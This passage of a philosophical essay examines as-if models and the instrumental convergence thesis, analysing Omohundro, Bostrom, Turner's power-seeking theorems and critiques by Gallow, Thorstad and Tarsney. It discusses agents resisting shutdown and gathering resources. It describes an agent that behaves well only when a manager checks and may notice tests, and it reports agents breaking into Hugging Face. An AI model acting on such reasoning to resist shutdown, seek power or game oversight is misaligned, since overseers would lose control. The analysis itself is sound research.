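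The cannonball claim is a Galilean idealization if someone plans to add air resistance later, and a minimalist one if its purpose is to isolate gravity. The billiard claim doesn't fit easily into any of Weisberg's three kinds. Friedman didn't plan to correct the player's equations, and he didn't think they described the causes of the shot. His claim is closest to Batterman's version of minimalism, in which systems behave alike although they work differently inside. But Batterman wants an explanation of why the differences don't matter, whereas Friedman offers only the remark about experts. Friedman's argument also doesn't depend on having several incompatible models, though a modeller could use an as-if model as one of them. He wants a model to have what Weisberg calls maximal predictive power.

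### Fit, prediction and process

Berg and Gigerenzer argue that behavioural economists, who often claim to replace as-if models with realistic psychology, have mostly kept the maximizer and added parameters to it. Early theorists of gambling thought that people maximized their expected winnings. This implied that people should pay any price for some bets with infinite expected winnings, so Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the utility of money. When experiments contradicted Bernoulli's theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) also transformed the probabilities. In all three theories, the person weighs every outcome, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Berg and Gigerenzer doubt that people make risky choices this way, and think economists should study how successful decision-makers actually choose.

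They also complain that economists confuse fitting data with predicting it. One of their examples is a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people care about fairness. For someone who receives x while another person receives a larger amount y, the model gives a utility of

$$U = x - \alpha\,(y - x),$$

where α measures how much the person dislikes being behind. Suppose a player can accept $20 of a shared $100, leaving $80 for the other player, or refuse, in which case neither gets anything. She refuses. Accepting would have given her 20 − 60α, so her α must be above one third. It would be circular to explain her refusal by her high α, since the refusal is the only evidence for it.

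To test the model, we could use the same α to predict a different choice. If her α is above one third, the model predicts that she will prefer $10 for each player to $12 for herself and $30 for the other, because 12 − 18α is less than 10. If she takes the $12, the model has failed. An economist who instead estimated a new α for the second game would not discover this. Berg and Gigerenzer cite a critique by Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked, who found that Fehr and Schmidt's estimates differed between data sets.

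Moscati replies that Gigerenzer's preferred models are as-if models too. In one of them, the priority heuristic, a person first compares the worst outcomes of two gambles and considers their other features only if those outcomes are too close to decide between. Moscati argues that even this is too demanding for people to carry out, consciously or unconsciously. He doesn't conclude that economists should abandon such models, because he thinks a mechanism can help explain choices without being real. He limits this view to decision theory as it stands now and allows that it might not hold later.

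Moscati's defence is weaker for AI systems, because researchers can record every number inside a network as it computes an answer. The numbers are hard to interpret, but researchers can inspect the process directly, which economists in 1953 could not do with a manager's thinking.

### Preferences as patterns of choice

Some economists deny that their models need to describe how people make choices. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argue that economists designed their models only to explain choices, so evidence from brain scans or questionnaires can neither confirm nor refute them. An economist writing for Econlib (2006) agrees that evidence about one subject can't refute claims about an unrelated one, just as a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but complains that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics a separate subject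 by definition. Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, argues that standard economics has content that choices can't reveal, and so already uses other kinds of evidence.

Gul and Pesendorfer's view belongs to the tradition of revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938 to try to remove unobservable utilities from economics. The theory requires a shopper's purchases to be consistent with each other. Suppose that on Monday apples cost $1 and pears $2, and a shopper spends $8 on two apples and three pears. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and she spends $8 on three apples and two pears. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $7. She therefore seems to prefer each basket to the other, and no utility function that rises with the amount of fruit can fit both purchases. If a shopper's purchases contain no such conflicts, economists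 can construct a utility function that fits them. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, describes how they then use the function to predict choices they haven't observed.

Beck gives two common objections to identifying preferences with patterns of choice. One is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example he takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Someone who concludes that Sam prefers wasabi will probably predict his next meal badly. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) replies that economists need to consider beliefs only when they describe the options, and can still treat preferences as patterns in behaviour.

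The other objection is that a preference can't cause choices if it is just a pattern in them. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) replies that the theory can explain choices by unifying them, without identifying their causes. But to know whether an AI's behaviour will continue in new circumstances, we usually need to know what causes it.

How we describe the options creates a further problem. In another of Thoma's examples, a person drinks coffee one day and tea the next, because she has an important meeting on the second day and coffee makes her nervous. Her preferences are consistent if we treat "tea before a meeting" and "tea on a quiet day" as different options. This seems reasonable, but we could also make the inconsistent shopper's preferences consistent by treating Monday's pears and Tuesday's pears as different goods. If we can always divide the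 options more finely, no behaviour can count against the theory.

### Any behaviour maximizes some utility function

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. It applies to the forecast that capable AI systems will avoid sure losses and so maximize expected utility. Thornley attacked the reasoning behind that forecast, but Shah objected that every possible agent maximizes some utility function, so we can't use the conclusion to predict anything about what the AI will do.

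Take a robot that twitches according to a long list of random numbers. Let h be a complete history of everything that it observes and does, and define

$$U(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one that the list requires,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The robot always gets a utility of 1, and no other behaviour could do better. It is a perfect expected-utility maximizer, but it doesn't acquire resources, resist being switched off or pursue anything we would call a goal. The utility function is also useless for predicting the robot, because we need the list of twitches to write the function down. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states more generally that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

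One reply is to restrict what the utility function can depend on. Suppose an agent pays a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for an apple. If its utility depends only on the fruit and money it ends up with, and it prefers more money to less, no utility function justifies these trades, so the theory now rules out some behavior. Similarly, language models' answers could have contradicted the theory in Mazeika and colleagues' measurements, because the researchers gave each described outcome one utility, whatever it was compared with.

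The restriction can also be too narrow. Suppose an assistant must write a report without opening private files. It could produce the same report with or without opening them, so a utility function that depends only on the finished report can't distinguish obedience from disobedience. A looser restriction would allow utilities over histories but require the function to be much simpler than the behaviour it describes. A list of a million random twitches, each left or right, takes about a million bits to write down, whereas "more money is better" takes a few words.

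Any such restriction needs evidence that it fits the AI in question. Defenders of the forecast can argue that if developers reward an agent for getting results, such as software that passes its tests, an agent that goes round in circles will score badly and training will change it. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on facts about training that don't follow from the theorems. Shah himself thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI. Grace (2021) accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that there is still pressure towards goal-directedness, since an agent that cares about outcomes can gain by resolving conflicts among its preferences. That argument assumes an agent that already cares about outcomes, which the twitching robot doesn't.

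### When the circumstances change

A utility function can have real content and fit past behaviour well, but still fail in new circumstances. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a similar criticism of the models that governments used to choose economic policies. Suppose people expect inflation of 2%, and unemployment follows the rule

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^{e}),$$

where π is actual inflation and π^e is expected inflation, all in per cent. In years with inflation of 0%, 2% and 4%, unemployment is 6%, 5% and 4%. An economist who sees only these figures will fit the line u = 6 − 0.5π perfectly, and may advise the government to raise inflation to 8% to bring unemployment down to 2%. But once the government does this every year, people will come to expect 8%, and unemployment will return to 5%. The policy changes the expectations on which the fitted line depended.

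Lucas accepted models of people as optimizers, but he wanted economists to build them from people's tastes and the available technology, which he expected to stay the same when policies changed. For AI, the corresponding question is whether the utilities we fit stay the same when circumstances change. They can change with further training, as they did when Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match a simulated citizens' assembly. New instructions, new tools or less supervision might also change them.

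On a table with a slower cloth, a billiard player who really solved the equations would only have to put in the new friction, while one who relies on practice would probably misjudge several shots before adapting. The as-if model fits both players on their usual table, so we can't tell from their shots there which method each one uses.

Suppose an AI agent books flights for a company, and in 1,000 bookings on one website it always picks the cheapest suitable flight. An analyst fits a utility function in which a lower price is better, and it matches every booking. If the agent failed to pick the cheapest suitable flight more than 0.3% of the time, the chance of 1,000 such picks in a row would be less than 5%, so she can be confident about the next booking on the same website. But at least three processes could have produced this record.

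| What the agent does | Site sorts by price, manager checks | Ten flights in random order, manager checks | Site sorts by price, nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the prices | Always cheapest | Always cheapest | Always cheapest |
| Takes the first flight on the list | Always cheapest | Cheapest 10% of the time | Always cheapest |
| Tries to please a manager who likes low prices | Always cheapest | Always cheapest | Unknown |

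Another thousand bookings under the original conditions wouldn't help the analyst distinguish these agents. Without looking inside the network, she could shuffle the list to find out whether the agent just takes the first flight listed. It would be harder to test whether the agent is trying to please the manager, because it might realize that someone is watching the test. She also has to think of a condition before she can vary it.

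Trained agents have made mistakes like that of the agent that takes the first flight. In one experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the far right of each level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Its behaviour in training was equally consistent with trying to collect the coin and trying to reach the end.

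The analyst doesn't need a complete account of how the network works. If an engineer could show that the agent's choice depends on the prices, and not on the order of the list or on whether anyone is checking, the analyst would have good reason to expect the agent to choose cheap flights on a new website. She would still know little about what it would do with a budget of its own.

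## Instrumental convergence as a minimalist model

Forecasts about what a capable AI agent would do with its own budget often rest on an idea called instrumental convergence. Whatever the agent is trying to achieve, it can probably achieve more with extra money, computers and time, and nothing once it is switched off. Agents with very different goals would therefore all have reason to gather resources and stay in operation. The people who developed this idea deliberately left out how such an agent works inside because they thought those details made no difference, which is the kind of claim a minimalist idealizer makes.

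### Chess robots and digits of pi

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" would share certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless someone deliberately counteracted them. The systems would try to improve themselves, keep their goals unchanged, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources.

Omohundro explained the argument with a chess robot in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A robot that values only chess will try to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. Omohundro said he didn't care what a system's goal was, or whether it consisted of neural networks, theorem provers or something else, as long as it took the actions most likely to achieve the goal. He later reduced the argument to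 the chess robot and its off switch in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), where he reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. He thought that almost any level of it could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about calculating digits of pi. But some things are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list of these things is close to Omohundro's: survival, stable final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

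Omohundro and Bostrom differ over how rational the agent has to be. Omohundro expected a self-improving system to look for inconsistencies in its own preferences and remove them when this didn't take too many resources, until it behaved like an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley's objection that an agent can avoid sure losses without complete preferences applies to this step. Bostrom didn't need the step, and pointed out that an agent that never meets a clever bookmaker loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them.

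Bostrom also listed exceptions. A software agent that can easily copy itself may not care whether a particular copy survives. An agent may change its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent with poor technology or strong rivals. Improving its thinking doesn't always help an agent either. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain. Where the thesis does apply, Bostrom claimed we can predict which means an agent will pursue but not the specific actions it will take to get them.

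### What the thesis leaves out

As a minimalist model, the thesis keeps one cause, which is that an agent predicts the effects of its actions and chooses the ones that serve some future goal. It leaves out the agent's architecture, its training and the content of its goal. These omissions are abstractions. The idealization is that the agent recognizes every useful means to its goal, whereas real agents overlook some. A minimalist has to claim that for capable agents these oversights make no difference to the phenomenon, and Bostrom did say that his method of prediction becomes more useful as the agent becomes more intelligent.

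Omohundro and Bostrom expected the same forecast with or without the missing details, so they had no Galilean plan to add them.

Strevens's test for such a claim is to remove or change a factor and see whether the phenomenon still follows. Omohundro and Bostrom did this informally for the content of the goal. If we replace playing chess with computing digits of pi or making paperclips, the agent still does better by staying on. But they chose these examples, and it is easy to think of a goal for which this is false, such as being switched off by noon. The claim is only that staying on helps with most goals, which is hard to check without a way to count goals.

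### Power and symmetry

Turner and colleagues proposed a way of counting. They worked with Markov decision processes, and first needed a definition of power. They took it to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measured it by how well an agent would do on average if it started from a given state and then acted optimally:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

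Here V* is the value of the best policy from state s when the reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can't change it. It then averages over a probability distribution of reward functions, and the fraction in front turns a discounted total into a reward per step. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power.

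Suppose a robot at a starting point can go left or right. Going left takes it to a single end state, and going right takes it to a junction where it can choose any of three other end states. Once it reaches an end state, it stays there forever. The robot doesn't discount the future, so only the reward of its end state matters. We assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four end states and weight all 24 possible assignments equally.

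The left end state then has an average reward of 2.5, so its power is 2.5. At the junction the robot can take the best of three rewards. The best is 4 in the 18 assignments where the 4 lies on the right, and 3 in the other six, so the junction has a power of 3.75. Going right therefore seeks power, and it is optimal in 18 of the 24 assignments, since the robot should go left only when the 4 is there.

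Power-seeking and optimality don't always go together, so the result isn't true by definition. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment with random rewards in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often. Power depends on how much each goal gains from a state, while how often an action is optimal depends only on how many goals favor it, not on the size of the gain.

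The 18 comes from a symmetry in the environment. In any of the six assignments where left is best, swapping the reward on the left with the reward of one of the right-hand end states makes right best. Each assignment allows three such swaps, and no two swaps produce the same assignment, so the six that favour left give 18 that favour right. Turner and colleagues state the general condition by saying that the options on one side must contain a copy of the options on the other. The count doesn't depend on the actual numbers, so rewards of 5, 10, 70 and 1,000 would also give 18 out of 24.

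In their theorems, "most reward functions" refers to this kind of shuffling. They take any reward function and list every version of it made by shuffling its rewards among the states. At least as many of these versions favor the larger set of options as favor the smaller one, whichever reward function they start with. In the robot's case, they would also shuffle the rewards of the starting point and the junction, but the robot passes through each of those only once, so the proportion stays the same, at 540 out of 720.

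This kind of vote gives each shuffled version equal weight, but developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling. If the left end state is the robot's off position and its owner wants it to switch off after finishing its work, she will put the highest reward there on purpose. The other 18 assignments are irrelevant to her robot. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Philosophers, including J. Dmitri Gallow, have also considered what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its desires.

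The symmetry also depends on how far the agent looks ahead. Suppose the robot discounts with γ = 0.4 and the junction gives no reward. The right-hand end states are one step further away than the left one, so their rewards count for 0.4 as much. A reward of 4 on the right is then worth 1.6 and beats only a 1 on the left. Right is now best in six assignments and left in 18. Adding an empty step before the left end state would make the delays equal again, and 18 assignments would favour the junction at any γ above zero. Turner and colleagues' result about off switches therefore concerns agents that care about long-run average reward.

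For such agents, the result covers many environments. An off state usually has no exits, while a working agent can usually reach many other states in which it could stay. Most shufflings of any reward function therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, where a ghost can kill the player at once, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, including those unrelated to the usual score. The theorem rules out only settling in a particular spot, so a robot may still cross the middle of a room. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they warn that they haven't proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

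### Agents that don't maximize

The 2021 theorems assume an optimal policy, which no trained network has in a complicated environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this assumption and shows that many decision-making procedures, including some very bad ones, produce the same tendency.

One of these is satisficing, which means setting a threshold and picking at random among the outcomes that reach it. A robot that accepts any reward of at least 3 doesn't favour the left in any of the 24 assignments. In 12 of them, the left end state has a reward of 1 or 2, so the robot always goes right. In the other 12, each side has one acceptable end state, so the robot goes each way half the time.

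A robot with little time to think might consider two end states at random, possibly the same one twice, and take the better. When the 4 is on the left, the robot picks it if it comes up at least once in the two draws, which has a probability of 7/16. So even then the robot goes right more often than left.

The table gives the results for these robots and several others. The first three columns of numbers show the number of assignments in which the robot is more likely to go right, equally likely to go either way, and more likely to go left.

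| How the robot chooses | Right | Equal | Left | Average chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 | 75% |
| Takes the lowest reward | 18 | 0 | 6 | 75% |
| Accepts any reward of at least 3 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 75% |
| Takes the better of two random end states | 24 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Picks an end state at random and goes there | 24 | 0 | 0 | 75% |
| Picks its first action at random | 0 | 24 | 0 | 50% |
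| Always goes left | 0 | 0 | 24 | 0% |

The 75% arises because the robots in the first five rows distinguish the end states only by their rewards. Averaged over all the ways of handing out the rewards, each robot must therefore choose every end state equally often, and three of the four are on the right. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general theorem of this kind for every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the available options, whether it favors high utility, favors low utility or ignores utility.

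A minimalist would count this as progress. Optimality looked essential in 2021, when it was in the paper's title and in the hypothesis of every main theorem. The 2022 paper drops that assumption, and the tendency to go right remains. By Strevens's test, perfect maximization was not a difference-maker for that tendency, so the fact that networks don't maximize is not yet a reason to reject the forecast. Turner later concluded that optimal policies are a misleading way to picture AI systems.

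The new result also gives a stronger bound. The 2021 theorems guarantee only that the larger set of options gets at least half of the decisive votes, though Turner and colleagues suspected that a much larger set would win by a larger margin. Turner and Tadepalli proved that if one set contains n copies of another, it gets at least n times as many decisive votes, as in the three-to-one margin at the junction.

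### Retargetability

Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a property they call retargetability. A decision-making procedure has parameters that someone can change, such as a utility function. The procedure is retargetable to the larger set of outcomes if each parameter setting that makes it favour the smaller set can be shuffled in n ways that make it favour the larger set, and all the resulting settings are different. The counting then works as it did for the robot, where each of the six settings that favour left produces three that favour right.

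The parameters don't have to be rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a Pac-Man player reads a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. Changing the 1 to any other number saves it, so the player survives under five of its six settings even though it has no preferences.

For trained systems, Turner and Tadepalli apply the property to the training process. The developer chooses a reward function, and training turns it into a policy. They ask whether a different reward function would have produced a policy that leads to a different outcome. The model's target is then the whole training method, of which a particular network is only one product. Their argument doesn't require the network to adopt its reward function as a goal, only that changing the rewards changes the network's behavior in the right way.

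They illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure and avoids deadly traps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so a procedure that can aim for any screen tends to leave. A weak learning method can't aim for just any screen. DQN, the design DeepMind trained on Atari games in 2015, never learns to leave the first room, whichever items earn a reward, because it never discovers the places outside. A method that can explore three more rooms might stay in the first one for a key, but it leaves if we swap the key's reward with that of a sword in another room.

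Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods tend to be more retargetable, because we call a method good when it can teach an agent many different tasks. They speculate that sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning will therefore produce agents that seek power for most reward functions. In 2022 they thought this wasn't yet dangerous, because trained agents couldn't learn to carry out such complicated plans. That is less reassuring now that AI agents have broken into Hugging Face, although one break-in is little evidence of what most reward functions would produce.

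Their result also depends on what a system is choosing between. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has five possible actions. Suppose that climbing down the ladder is safe and the other four are fatal. A procedure that aims for the final screen with the highest reward will usually climb down, because most screens require a living player. If a procedure instead picks the immediate action with the highest reward, the player will die under four out of five ways of placing that reward. The same theorem applies to both procedures, since both are retargetable, but it favours survival for the first and death for the second.

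This matters for language models because training them to predict text is closer to rewarding immediate actions, while rewarding them for a finished program that works is closer to rewarding outcomes. Applying the theorem to a particular model requires evidence about which description better fits the model's behaviour. There are also formal gaps, since Turner and Tadepalli didn't see how to apply their result to environments with infinitely many states that the agent only partly observes.

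### What is left when optimality goes

The robot that picks an end state at random causes some trouble for the minimalist reading. It has no preference among the end states, and it can't be retargeted in the ordinary sense because changing the rewards doesn't affect it. It still satisfies the formal definition, since it never favours the left and so there are no settings to redirect. If a robot without preferences can satisfy the definition, the thesis can't be explained just by agents pursuing what they prefer.

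But this robot, unlike the one with a random first action, selects a destination and then gets there. Turner and Tadepalli compare the difference to that between driving to a randomly chosen place and turning the steering wheel at random. In the original example, the robot with a random destination goes to the junction 75% of the time and the other robot 50%. The gap is small because the junction is one step away. Suppose instead that the junction is ten steps away, with two possible actions at each step, one of which is correct and the other of which leads to the left end state. A robot that picks every action at random reaches the junction once in 1,024 attempts on average, while the robot with a random destination still goes there three-quarters of the time.

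We can now apply Strevens's procedure to the whole example. The tendency to go right remains if we remove the robot's preference for high rewards or its ability to compare all the options. If we remove its ability to steer to a distant outcome, the tendency disappears once the path is long enough. It also disappears if we build in a fixed preference for the left, or if we remove two of the three end states on the right, which makes the two sides equal. So three factors make a difference: an environment with more outcomes on one side, the ability to reach a chosen outcome, and the absence of a strong built-in preference for the side with fewer outcomes.

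Goal-directed optimization, which the thesis treated as a single cause, therefore has two parts here, choosing a goal and achieving it. Only the second is needed to explain why the robot tends to go right.

Bostrom's thesis, however, is not only about where agents tend to go. It also claims that certain means help agents achieve their goals, and the random chooser doesn't fit that claim. At the junction it picks one of three rewards at random and gets 2.5 on average, the same as at the left end state, so the extra options don't help it. It also has no more power at the junction under the version of Turner and colleagues' definition that covers agents that don't act optimally. The satisficer does gain, because at least one acceptable reward is always available at the junction, while on the left it has an even chance of getting one.

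The difference would show if the robot had to give up reward to keep its options open. Suppose it has to choose a direction before it learns the rewards, and going right lowers its total reward by 1. A maximizer would still go right, because the junction is worth 1.25 more to it than the left end state. An agent that gets nothing from the extra options has no reason to accept even a tenth of that loss. Preferences are therefore not a difference-maker for the bare tendency to end up with more options, but they are for the forecast that an AI would give something up to keep its options open, which is closer to what people fear when they imagine an AI resisting shutdown.

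Developers can most directly control the third factor, a built-in leaning. A developer who trains an assistant to stop whenever someone tells it to is trying to give it a leaning like that of the robot that always goes left, but only in that one situation. If the training works, the theorems don't apply to that assistant. Omohundro allowed for this when he said that the drives would appear unless someone counteracted them.

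## Whether goal-directed optimization is what makes the difference

A minimalist model can fail because the factor it keeps is too weak to produce the phenomenon, or because a factor it leaves out determines the result. The instrumental convergence argument keeps one factor, the agent's skill at pursuing goals, and leaves out what the goals are. Several philosophers have checked the reasoning by working out what a perfectly rational agent would do, assuming as little as possible about its goals. Experimenters have also tested whether language models avoid shutdown when given the chance.

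### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates the claim that money, technology or power would be useful to an agent that had them from the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Bostrom had conflated the two. Gallow could do a lot with a billion dollars, for example, but he isn't likely to pursue it, because he would probably fail and would rather spend the time on other things. We can predict how an agent will behave only from the claim about pursuit.

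To test that claim he imagines a superintelligence called Sia and makes four assumptions:

1. Sia chooses whatever has the highest expected utility.
2. Her desires are a random draw. No outcome is likely to please her more than any other, she is as likely to like an outcome unusually well as unusually badly, and her attitude to one outcome reveals nothing about her attitude to another.
3. Outcomes include her own choices. Calculating digits of π all day is a different outcome from stopping to seize a computer and then calculating more of them, and she may care about the difference.
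4. We can give her any decision we like.

If Sia has only two options, and neither leads to further choices, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is to destroy humanity and the other is to dance.

With more options, some biases appear. One is towards options that leave less to chance, if we also assume that Sia's desires follow a bell curve. Suppose one option has a certain result, another is a coin toss between two results, and a third is an even lottery over four. Sia picks them with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. A lottery's expected utility is an average over its possible results, so it is less likely to be extreme. The certain option is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst.

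She also tends to choose options that leave her more choices later. If ten prizes appear one per day and she must take one, she has only a 10% chance of taking the first, because the best prize is usually one of the other nine. The robot at the junction went right for the same reason.

The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping her desires. Suppose she will choose between two prizes, but a change of desires would make her certain to choose the first. Keeping her desires leaves two possible outcomes and changing them leaves one. If each of these three outcomes is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times out of three. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, the bias depends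 on the assumption that Sia judges the change by her present desires.

None of this amounts to a drive to survive or gather resources. Suppose Sia can stop safely now or play Russian roulette, and after each round she survives she gets the same choice again, up to ten times. Ten of her eleven possible plans involve playing at least one round. If she is equally likely to adopt any of them, her preference for having later choices makes her very likely to risk death. Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". For example, people asked for a number up to a billion favour round ones, but hardly anyone will say exactly 500,000,000.

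When readers questioned a draft, Gallow said that they should object to how he spreads probabilities over desires, and asked which other distribution he should use. A critic could start by questioning the assumption that Sia's attitudes to different outcomes are unrelated, since most goals people give machines have more structure. Suppose an agent wants as much as possible of some randomly chosen product. It can make 10 units a day for ten days, or spend the first day getting a machine that makes 20 a day. With the machine it ends up with 180 units instead of 100, whatever the product is, so an agent with any goal of this kind would prefer to get the machine. For Sia, "180 units with the machine" and "100 units without it" are just two outcomes with unrelated values, so she is equally likely to prefer either.

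Gallow's result therefore shows that rationality alone gives no reason to expect AI systems to gather resources, not that they won't. Predicting that they will also requires assuming that their goals depend on how much of something there is and not much on how it is produced. Rewarding an agent only for measurable results might produce such goals, while training it to respect prohibitions might not.

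### How much power the argument needs

The philosopher David Thorstad asks how strong a version of the thesis would justify fears of catastrophe. In Thorstad (2026), *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he distinguishes three:

- Goal Realization: some things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

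Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An agent with several goals may likewise value power without being willing to do anything to get it. Someone who predicts a catastrophe has to show that AI agents would care so little about people that they would accept the loss of humanity's future in exchange for power.

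He then argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't establish this. Their most striking result concerns shutdown, and it fits most naturally at a later stage of the argument, where someone suggests switching off an AI that is already trying to take over. It doesn't show that the AI would try to take over. They also define power as the ability to achieve goals, and an agent could seek that kind of power to save whales.

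He also objects that developers could exploit the counting of end states. Suppose that in the robot example there are four equally weighted end states, with "off" on the left and the other three on the right. An engineer could replace "off" with a room that the robot can never leave, where it can choose among nine harmless dreams. Nine of the twelve end states would then be on the left, so the robot would go left for three-quarters of the ways of assigning rewards. If this worked, the shutdown problem would have an easy fix. If it failed because a clever agent would treat nine dreams much like a single off state, then counting states was a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

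I find the second possibility more believable. A defender could answer that only differences that usually matter to an agent's goals should count, and that working states differ in more of those ways than dreams do. That may well be true, but it is a claim about which goals agents will have, and the theorems were supposed to hold without such a claim.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, so it matters little what it would have done if those goals had been shuffled. Thorstad might rate helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one, and adding blackmail and murder to his options hardly changes the odds of that. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) had already criticized the theorems for leaving out the designers'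 judgement. He also thought it odd to model agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have proved a theorem that does include training. As Thorstad sets it out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent learns a reward function that makes it behave perfectly in every situation it met during training, and all such functions are equally likely. The agent then meets a new situation, where it can shut down or move to a state to which it can always return. If it cares enough about the distant future, swapping two rewards in any learned function that favours shutdown gives an equally likely function that doesn't. The chance of shutdown is therefore at most one half, and it falls as the number of such states grows.

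The argument depends mostly on the equal probabilities, which Thorstad rejects. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one. Trained networks also apply what they have learned to new cases, but they don't always learn the intended lesson, as with the video-game agent that ran past its coin. How a network extends its training is a factual question that can't be settled by assuming equal probabilities or by analogy with a decent person.

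The same is true of Thorstad's evidence about moral understanding. He told GPT-4o, a chatbot that he admits was far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is some evidence against the idea that a machine would follow its instructions absurdly literally. It is weaker evidence about what an agent does over a long task, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face could presumably have explained why people shouldn't break into websites.

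### When near-absolute power is within reach

Christian Tarsney defends a more modest version of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He assumes an expected-utility maximizer that makes a finite series of choices, which lead to one of finitely many final outcomes. Its goals are random in the sense that shuffling them among the outcomes never changes their probability, no pattern of goals is impossible, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent to everything. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the agent's attitudes to different outcomes are independent.

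He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to outcomes. Suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a probability of 60%, with the rest split evenly, and more computing power would raise the 60% to 80%. The agent could then better achieve whatever it wants, so every agent that isn't indifferent among the outcomes prefers the extra computing power and would run at least a small risk to get it. If the extra computing power helps with only some outcomes and has no drawback, a random agent is still more likely to take it than to refuse it.

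Tarsney thinks survival is an example. If an agent is destroyed, outcomes have certain probabilities, and if it survives, it could roughly reproduce those probabilities by doing nothing. This argument fails for Gallow's Sia, because she may care whether she is off or merely idle. Tarsney's description better fits an agent that cares only about the state of a warehouse, while Gallow's better fits one that cares about obeying an order to shut down.

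Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then rank every pair of options correctly for all random agents. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one outcome and get an even lottery over the other three. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of one half, leaving one-sixth for each of the others. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and dislikes the fourth gets an expected score of 1 with the first power and 5/6 with the second. An agent that wants only one of the four gets 1/3 with the first and 1/2 with the second. Which power a random agent prefers depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance about agents' goals.

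The table compares what each argument assumes.

| | Where goals come from | Choices available | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallow | A random draw, with unrelated attitudes to different outcomes, including the agent's own choices | Any decision we specify, with no claim about which decisions are common | Even odds between two plans, and some bias towards certainty, later choices and unchanged desires |
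| Krakovna and Kramár | An even draw from all reward functions that fit the training | A new situation with shutdown as one option | Shutdown has a chance of at most one half |
| Thorstad | Designers and training, which may give an agent several goals at once | Choices in which great power would cost humanity its future | None without evidence about the agent's goals |
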